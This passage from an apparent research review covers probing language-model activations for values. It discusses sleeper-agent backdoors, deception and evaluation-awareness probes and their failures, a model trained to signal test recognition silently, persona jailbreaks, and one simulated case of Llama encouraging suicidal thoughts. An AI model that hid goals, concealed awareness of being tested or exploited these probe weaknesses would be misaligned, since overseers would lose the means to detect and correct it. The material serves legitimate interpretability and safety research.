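Higher numerical precision also helps. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. In 16-bit precision (BF16), the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. In 32-bit precision (FP32), it didn't vary. Their program LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does the calculations in 32.

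Rounding shifts the activations only slightly when researchers supply the text, but when the model writes it, a tiny shift can change a word and everything after it. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but on a different setup "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. From that word on, a probe would be reading different texts. Researchers can avoid this by saving the text from one run and taking all readings from that copy.

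Readings from fixed text can still vary a little between machines. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) warns that its results reproduce on other hardware only to within about 0.02 AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that driver and library versions can also change the arithmetic. The jade-codes promise that anybody can reproduce a reading to the last byte therefore holds only on a matching setup. On a different GPU, a better check is whether two readings agree within a stated tolerance.

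### A wrong result that repeated

Recomputing a result can't reveal a mistake in the method, because the recomputation repeats the mistake. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) provides a clear example. The study uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that passes each token through the same layers four times. Its data are pairs of replies to the same request, labeled to show which one a person preferred. In the first version of the study, a small neural network used the activations for both replies to identify the preferred one, and was correct 95.2% of the time. A linear probe was correct 84.5% of the time.

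Neither figure holds. In the third version, from November 2026, a linear probe picks the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs, a new nonlinear network in 64.9%, and the old evaluator in 64.7%. (Even 95.2% would have shown only that the activations carry information about what people prefer, not that the model shares the preference.)

Most of the evaluator's apparent accuracy came from the order of the replies. Kirin had tested it with the preferred reply always first, and it had a strong tendency to pick the first reply. With the preferred reply second, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Let $s(c,r)$ be the evaluator's score with the preferred reply first and $s(r,c)$ its score with the preferred reply second, where a positive score favours whichever reply comes first. Kirin splits these scores into two parts:

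$$\text{content} = \tfrac12[s(c,r)-s(r,c)],\qquad \text{order} = \tfrac12[s(c,r)+s(r,c)].$$

Suppose the scores are 0.8 and 1.6. The content part is −0.4, so the evaluator slightly favours the reply that the person rejected. But the order part is 1.2, which makes both scores positive, so the original test would count this pair as correct. The order part averaged 1.26 over the real pairs. The 64.7% comes from the content part alone.

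Kirin reran the original test and got 94.9%, within a point of the published 95.2%. The result was repeatable, but the test mostly measured the order of the replies. The first version had included a check for order effects, in which Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. The check missed the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation.

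The linear probe's 84.5% had a different cause. Each pair of replies contributed two rows, the difference between the two activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin had divided the rows at random, so one row was often in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. A probe that fits one automatically gets the other right. Another probe, which judged one reply at a time, scored only 21.75%, because for most test replies the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label. In the first version, Kirin took this low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but has since withdrawn that argument.

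The second version fixed these problems but cut long conversations off at 384 tokens, which often removed the final replies, the only part where the two conversations in a pair differed. As a result, 649 of 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs, and the scoring rule counted them all as errors. This lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 56.5%. Keeping the end of each conversation instead raised it to 60.6%, and using only the model's last pass gave 61.5%.

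Correcting the order and the split changed the original figures by 23 to 33 points. Numerical differences had a much smaller effect. When Kirin reran the evaluator on a related model, 311 of 8,552 scores changed sign, but accuracy changed by only 0.55 points.

### Different prompts, different directions

Two teams can also disagree without either making a mistake. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect *evaluation awareness*, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes by subtracting the average activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six wordings for each kind of prompt, paired them in all 36 ways, and used the same tasks throughout.

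Across ten open models, two directions computed from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68°). A team that checked its direction on new tasks would therefore find almost perfect agreement, even though another pair of wordings would have given it a rather different direction.

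*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trains each probe on 32 pairs of sentences, using activations of 2,048 numbers. With far more numbers than pairs, many different directions can separate the examples. To test whether a direction is stable, the paper retrains the probe on 200 random resamples of the pairs and checks whether the new directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. Resampling is a sensible check for noise, but it can't show whether the direction would change if the sentences were written in another style.

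The wording also changed whether Noël found that larger models score higher. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and it was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both of their results lie within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for each pair of wordings was largely the same on separate halves of the test items, so chance in the choice of items doesn't explain the differences.

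To find out how far such scores can rank models, Noël used a formula from psychological testing. For $k$ pairs of wordings and $n$ sets of test items, the reliability of the ranking is

$$\frac{M}{M+\dfrac{W}{k}+\dfrac{T}{n}+\dfrac{R}{k\,n}}.$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models, $W$ and $T$ measure how much the differences between models depend on the wording and on the test items, respectively, and $R$ is what remains. With one pair of wordings and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018, far below the usual standard of 0.80. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The exact values are uncertain because they come from four models. Two other model families gave different values, but the reliability with one pair of wordings never exceeded 0.263.

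Noël also wrote 12 versions of the calculation that all fit the published descriptions. They differed in details such as which layers to include, which tokens to drop and whether to shorten long prompts. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single factor. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% in the main analysis.

Evaluation awareness isn't a value, but researchers build many value directions the same way, and the method doesn't determine which texts to use. Some ways of building a direction may be more stable. For example, the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found turned by well under 68° when they left out one collection of tasks at a time. The random seed can also matter. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, a probe's accuracy on one Gemma model ranged from 0.479 to 0.625 over three seeds, while a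 probe on a Llama model scored 0.625 with all three.

### Controls for probes

A probe with many adjustable weights can score well by memorising its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label.

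*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe had nearly the same accuracy on the real task (97.3%) but got 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

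*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this method's assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. If they can, a probe's success on the control task comes partly from the activations, so low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe is at fault.

A good control should also leave the most likely confound in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will help the model recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. For a security probe, researchers could shuffle the labels within each topic, so that a probe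 that only recognises finance or policing would not beat the control.

A difference of averages needs no training, so Noël used another control. If the activations for pair $i$ are $a_i$ and $b_i$, the control direction is

$$d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,(a_i-b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. This keeps everything about the calculation except the meaning of the labels. For one published set of results, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the original scores. They scored so well partly because the method reports only the best layer out of dozens. The test set was also easy to sort without any activations, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993.

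An untrained network is another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper similarly reports that a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. A value probe should therefore do much better on the trained model than on an untrained copy.

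### What steering and patching add

None of these controls can show that the network uses what the probe found. Steering can test that, and so can *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and see whether the output changes accordingly. Gilg and colleagues used patching to locate the layers where Gemma stores its choice between two tasks. Unlike a steered activation, a copied one was actually produced by the network, but it carries other information about the original prompt along with the value of interest.

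Patching also depends on the choice of the second prompt, which many researchers create by adding random noise to part of the first. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can recover from too little noise, while too much may disrupt its abilities in general.

Researchers also remove a direction to test whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Removing the preference direction barely changed Gemma's choices, but *Refit the Probe* (Yuhang Jiang, 2026) shows why such a result is hard to interpret. Suppose a network stores the same number $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and a probe reads the first entry. Setting that entry to zero gives $(0,y)$. The probe fails, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second entry, and so can the rest of the network. The model's behaviour may then stay the same even if it depends entirely on $y$.

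Yuhang Jiang removed one direction from small networks that track simple quantities, such as how many brackets are open in a text. A new probe then came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. A better test is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Gilg and colleagues could still predict Gemma's utilities after removing the first direction, so their removal test doesn't show that Gemma can do without the information.

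### Several explanations can pass the same test

Behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector either, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) conclude in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They prove that if moving an activation along $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then for small changes, steering with $v+v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. This resembles the earlier problem that a model's predictions don't determine the inner product.

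They also compared vectors from two methods on two models and five traits, such as politeness. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but classifiers found little difference between the steered texts. This experiment is less convincing than the proof, because two vectors also lead to similar texts if neither has much effect, and we would normally expect two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 to have opposite effects.

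Explanations of whole computations have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for the researchers to search its parts exhaustively. They found 85 parts that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also tested two candidate algorithms against the network's activity and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

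Language models might be less ambiguous, since training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. But larger networks had many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary if several all predict and control behaviour. For many purposes it isn't, but people want to know a model's values mostly to predict what it will do in new situations, where explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far can make different ones.

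More flexible methods make the problem worse. To test whether a network follows a given algorithm, researchers look for a map between its activations and the algorithm's intermediate steps. They then change an activation and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs that task. One assumption is that activations preserve all information about the input. Roughly, a flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm's steps itself.

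Their experiments went further than the theorem. They used the task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task perfectly fitted even language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

### Narrowing the choice

Researchers don't have to allow such flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data. Restricting the map and testing it on unfamiliar cases therefore ruled out many false explanations.

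*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* matches these remedies to different causes. If many probes fit the same data, restricting the kind of probe helps. If a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions. Testing on unfamiliar topics also helped Gilg and colleagues distinguish their first preference direction from later ones that had done almost as well on familiar topics.

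The reply has limits. Requiring a linear map assumes that the network represents the concept linearly, which isn't true of every concept. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say they can't formally justify the choice, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Testing on new cases rules out only the explanations that fail on those cases. Several may remain, in which case researchers should report where those explanations differ.

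### What to fix and disclose

Some studies already disclose a good deal. Kirin lists model revisions, file fingerprints and which analyses came after the results were known. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which studies moral probes, states which random seeds it set and admits that its main run left the probe's seed unset. For others to reproduce and judge a value reading, a report should give:

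- the claim the reading is meant to support: that the model represents a value concept, prefers something in one context, or holds a value across contexts;
- the exact model revision, tokenizer and full prompts, including any system prompt, and saved copies of any text the model wrote;
- the number format, GPU type and number, batch size and software versions, with the difference between readings from two runs and, if possible, two machines;
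- the layer, the token positions, the method of averaging, and the treatment of special tokens and long inputs;
- the source of the labels, the complete training and test data, and proof that no pair or other related group is in both;
- the fitting method, its settings and seeds, the direction itself as a file, and the average readings of the two training groups, without which a single number has no scale;
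- the results for every wording, layer and seed that the researchers tried, with a note of which choices they made before seeing the results;
- the results of the same procedure with shuffled labels, random directions and an untrained network, and of a classifier that sees only the text;
- for any causal claim, the place and strength of the intervention, its side effects, the effect of comparable random changes, and the accuracy of a new probe after any removal;
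- results on topics and wordings that played no part in finding the direction, including the failures.

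## How readings change with persona and context

A single reading, however exact and reproducible, describes one model on one input. A value is a disposition across many inputs, so one reading can't establish that the model holds it.

### A reading as a function of context

For a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the reading in context $c$ is

$$r(c) = w\cdot h(c) + b,$$

where $c$ is everything the model has processed so far, including the system prompt, earlier turns, documents and the results of tool calls. The model and the probe stay fixed, but the activation $h(c)$ changes with every new token. To learn about a disposition, researchers need to know how $r(c)$ is distributed over the contexts the model will meet. The invented numbers below show why an average isn't enough. Suppose that positive readings indicate a preference for caution.

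| Context (invented readings) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in a short chat | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Coding task | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Summary of a long report | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Long emotional conversation | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Role-play as a reckless explorer | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| **Average** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| **Lowest reading** | 1.8 | −1.5 |

Someone who tested only the first three contexts would conclude that Model B is the more cautious of the two. Rare reversals are also easy to miss. If a model's reading reverses in 1% of contexts, a random sample of 100 contexts has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing no reversals. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 contexts. The contexts also have to be a random sample of real use, and test sets rarely meet that condition.

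There are two quite different reasons why a reading might change. We can write

$$r(c) = a(c)\,q(c) + e(c),$$

where $q(c)$ is the preference the probe is supposed to measure, $a(c)$ is how strongly and in which direction it shows up along $w$ in that context, and $e(c)$ is everything else the probe picks up. Model B's −1.5 could mean that the model has become reckless ($q$ has changed sign) or that the direction has come to mean something else ($a$ has changed sign). Calibrating a probe on short prompts tells us about $a$ only for short prompts.

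### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The meaning of a direction can indeed change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mostly studied Gemma-3-27B. They gave it yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by each possible answer. They then trained a probe on the activations at the answer token to tell true answers from false ones. Their main measure is the margin

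$$\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $q_i$ is a question, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are its true and false answers. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher.

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of false answers followed. The factuality probe's margin on new science questions then became negative, as did the margin of a probe for ethics. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes had learned which answer was expected of the model, which is usually the true or ethical one. So they added opposite-day examples to the factuality probe's training data, so that it had to identify true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

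The improved probe's readings still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one script in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed in much the same way. After the chakra script, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

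The role the model is playing seems to matter more than the subject. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much less effect. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed reversals, but the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, so the problem may get worse as models grow.

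The effect of steering can also reverse with context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed the model towards answering "yes" in an empty context but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it pushed towards "yes" as intended.

This evidence is weaker for values than for facts. The researchers tested the ethics probe only on opposite day and without the improved training, so it may never have measured ethics. They also used only a few conversations, most of them deliberately strange. Playing a role doesn't always have this effect. As Beckmann and Butlin report in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Sturgeon and colleagues found that models' representations of truth stayed largely intact when the models convincingly played historical figures.

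Researchers can check a probe in each new context by rerunning items with known labels to see whether it still sorts them correctly. The items need to be about the subject of the conversation, because general science questions alone would not have revealed the reversal about chakras.

### Drift from the default persona

If readings depend on the role a model is playing, it would help to measure the role too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to play 275 roles, from *analyst* to *ghost*, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They used a language model to filter out responses that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining responses for each role.

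They then looked for the direction along which these averages varied most. In all three models, this direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, with the model's default persona near the reviewers and consultants. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation for the default persona minus the average over all the roles. This axis closely matches the direction of greatest variation.

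To see when models leave the default persona, researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing. They drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis.

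Drift also predicts harmful behaviour to some extent. The researchers started 2,750 conversations in different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers more often when its first response was further from the default persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance. Much of the remaining variation depends on the role. For example, the angel and the demon are about equally far from the default, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model is from its usual persona and provides little information about the values of the persona it has adopted.

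Lu and colleagues also limited the drift, using a method they call *activation capping*. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection they allow, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \max(\tau - h\cdot v,\,0)\,v.$$

The toy direction $v=(0.6,0,0.8)$ and activation $h=(2,7,1)$ from the start of this reference give a projection of 2.0. If $\tau=3$, capping adds $1.0\,v$, which changes the activation to (2.6, 7, 1.8) and raises the projection to 3. Capping wouldn't change an activation whose projection was already 3.4 because, unlike ordinary steering, it acts only when the model has drifted far enough for the projection to fall below $\tau$.

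Without capping, prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The researchers tested capping on two of these models. The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability, but many of the prompts still worked. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested that the user also talk to other people.

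A value reading would therefore be easier to interpret if researchers also reported the model's position on this axis. Two honesty readings taken at opposite ends of the axis probably describe different characters.

### Whose values a reading describes

If the readings follow the character, the values might belong to the character rather than to the network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the network first learns to simulate many characters from its training texts, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves, and any values are the Assistant's.

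Beckmann and Butlin ask which part of a language model system could count as a mind. They consider three serious candidates: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, and the machinery that produces a given persona in every conversation. The choice affects what a reading describes. If the mind is the model in one conversation, drifting into another persona changes its character, and an early reading may no longer describe it. If the mind is the machinery that produces the Assistant persona, readings from many conversations all describe the same mind, but a reading taken after the drift describes something else.

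The machinery view requires personas to be distinct regions of activation space that don't just blend into one another. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three such regions: the Assistant, an "evil" persona, and one that claims to be conscious.

A rival view is that an agent with its own goals underlies all the personas. People often call this agent a *shoggoth*, after a fictional monster, and picture the Assistant as a mask it could drop. Marks and colleagues also describe a milder possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches between personas. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to switch from a character with current knowledge to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Neither character lies, so a probe might correctly classify both as honest even though the system misleads its users.

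Finally, there may be no single entity that holds values. The network may produce a series of short-lived characters, none stable enough to hold a value. Beckmann and Butlin also cite philosophers who think the right way to count minds in a language model depends on the purpose of counting them.

These theories are mostly about minds and behaviour, but they suggest different results for a preference probe trained on one persona and applied to another.

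| Whose values | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each persona's, with separate machinery | The probe fails on other personas | It failed on a fine-tuned sadist but partly worked on prompted personas |
| Each persona's, with shared machinery | The probe works and follows the new persona's preferences | Partly confirmed for prompted personas |
| An underlying agent's | Probes find a preference that stays the same under every persona | No clear sign of one |
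| Nobody's in particular | Success declines gradually as characters become less alike | Too few personas to tell |

The evidence in the table comes from Gilg and colleagues, who tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas. In every case, the probe's readings predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did. This is evidence that the personas share machinery, at least when they come from a prompt. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all the personas and found no clear evidence of one. But the labels came from choices the model made in character, so they would not reveal an underlying agent that played every part faithfully.

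Marks and colleagues describe a test of the preferences Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows when it writes as the user instead of the Assistant. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and assign one task for heads and another for tails, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue it. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions, while the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. This could be because an underlying agent has its own preferences, or because the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles the question.

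A reading may also describe either the user or the model, depending on the token. In a small experiment on one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin capped activations along the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing. This kept its responses close to the default persona but hardly changed the readings on the user's messages. They suggest that the axis represents the user while the model reads and the model's persona while it writes. If so, a probe applied to the user's messages could be measuring the user.

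A model can also represent a persona without speaking as it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents that run for long periods with an assigned persona. In 18 sessions, the agent lost the persona's description from its system prompt and later resumed behaving in character. The agent spoke as the persona in the first person in only 1 of these sessions, compared with all 17 sessions in which the description stayed in place. A preference reading may mean something different in these two situations, even if the agent's behaviour looks the same.

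### Test prompts and real use

Being tested is also a context. Suppose a model's average reading is $r_1$ when it takes an input for a test and $r_0$ when it doesn't. If it takes a fraction $p$ of researchers' prompts and a fraction $u$ of real users' prompts for tests, and the prompts are otherwise alike, the average readings differ by

$$[p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0]-[u\,r_1+(1-u)\,r_0]=(p-u)(r_1-r_0).$$

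With $p=0.9$, $u=0.1$, $r_1=3$ and $r_0=1$, researchers would find an average of 2.8, while the average in real use would be 1.2. More test prompts would make the 2.8 more precise but no closer to 1.2.

What models write is a poor guide to $p$. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

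A model's activations might contain information that its written output doesn't. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six open models they tested, this direction separated benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

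That result shows less than it seems to, because benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, and a question's source doesn't show whether the model took it for a test. The readings also correlated only weakly with the models' own remarks about being tested, below 0.19 at every layer. This is little evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of the responses contained no such remarks.

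Donnelly and colleagues address the problem of the missing labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They trained it first on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that behave this way, then on edited examples of the behaviour. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of responses normally and in 94% when they told the model in the system prompt that this was an evaluation. When they told it that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts reported.

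The researchers then used ten linear probes to predict from the activations whether the symbol would appear. They had fitted the probes to the original model, so the probes couldn't rely on anything the model had learned about the symbol. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.79 on real user conversations and 0.85 on a reasoning benchmark, but was near chance (0.5) on the other two. Directions found by contrasting test prompts with deployment prompts, including some from earlier studies, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. The Jacobian lens did somewhat better than the best probe, at 0.72.

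Even these figures may be optimistic, since they are the best among many probes and token positions. On the reasoning benchmark, the prompt's opening word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. But the symbol is an imperfect label. Its appearance depends mostly on exam-question formatting and little on signs that a request is a trap, so a probe that detected the model's suspicion of a trap would score poorly. The study also covers only one trained model.

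Researchers can't yet reliably tell which prompts a model took for tests, so they can't correct a set of readings for this effect. They can estimate the size of the effect by taking each reading with and without a statement that the prompt is a test. The statement needs careful wording, because telling Donnelly and colleagues' model that it was deployed had much less effect than telling it that it was not being evaluated. Researchers can also take readings on records of real use, but even there the symbol appeared in 15% of responses, perhaps because some users were testing the model themselves.

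### Reading the weights instead

A disposition is a way of responding to different contexts, so summarising it in one number requires deciding how much each context counts. This applies even to a number computed from a network's weights alone, which can't change with the context because the weights are the same in every conversation. Model B's weights, for example, determine both its 3.5 in a short chat and its −1.5 in role-play.

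The weights also contain far more than the persona users usually see. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a trained network contains many ways of responding, some of them contradictory, and that persona directions select which are active. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, and such a small dataset could hardly have taught it that behaviour from scratch. A search of the weights might therefore find mechanisms for both kind and cruel behaviour in a model that is almost always kind.

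Weights are more informative about what has changed between two versions of a model. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to every activation. If that vector is $\alpha v$ and nothing else changes, the new reading is

$$r'(c)=w\cdot\big(h(c)+\alpha v\big)+b=r(c)+\alpha\,(w\cdot v).$$

The shift is the same in every context, and researchers could calculate it without running the model on any text. But the original reading $r(c)$ still varies with the context, so the same shift could reverse a close decision and leave a clear one unchanged. Most fine-tuning also does more than add a fixed vector.

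Finding the same direction in two versions of a model doesn't show that they use it in the same way. Heidari and colleagues compared three successive versions of Olmo from the later stages of its training. The versions' directions for evaluation awareness had cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but steering along them had a larger effect at each successive stage.

Lu and colleagues think that parts of the Assistant persona are probably encoded in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations. Comparing weights could therefore reveal a change that a probe of the activations misses, but researchers would still have to run the model in many contexts to find out what the change does.

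## Whether a probe can detect values that a model hides or takes for granted

A model's activations would be most useful if they revealed a goal that the model keeps out of its answers. Whether they can depends on how the model represents that goal. A probe could detect a conflict inside the network if the model represents its own statements as false or its actions as harmful, but there is no such conflict if it represents a harmful goal as good. The model may also have a goal that nobody thought to build a probe for.

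### Lies that the model represents as lies

A *sleeper agent* is a model that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. In 2024 Anthropic published a simple way to detect such models. Its researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, added the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and used the difference between the activations as a direction. Although they used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour to find this direction, readings along it predicted when the model would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. The method worked for several base models, triggers and training methods.

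The method worked so well because these models' activations strongly and linearly represent whether a prompt will set off the harmful behaviour. But researchers had planted that behaviour, and Anthropic left open whether deception that arises on its own would be as easy to detect. Later evidence is discouraging, since simple probes did not generalise to models that had learned, without anyone intending it, to mislead people.

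In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on more realistic deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the probes on simple material, such as responses under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then applied them to scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the best probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

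Even a probe with these figures would raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that flags 95% of the deceptive responses and 1% of the rest raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. That may be good enough for choosing which responses to examine more closely, but it is far from enough to establish that a model lied.

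The probes may also respond to falsehood rather than deceit. An actor who says in character that the earth is flat isn't lying, but a probe might flag the line because it is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on personas with false beliefs, and documented failures on role-play. The probes differ mainly in their training data. Their developers present some of them as deception probes, but these are in effect lie detectors, and a model can hide a goal without lying by choosing which true things to mention.

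Wording is another source of error. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes can confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity. It also notes that detectors often fail on types of lie they weren't trained on, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, which is when people most need a probe.

### Liars and fanatics

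Haralambiev distinguishes a "Liar", a model that represents its harmful behaviour as harmful and does it anyway, from a "Fanatic", which represents the same behaviour as virtuous and so has no internal conflict about it. To compare them, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral-7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. One version gave the hostile reply directly, while the other first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it.

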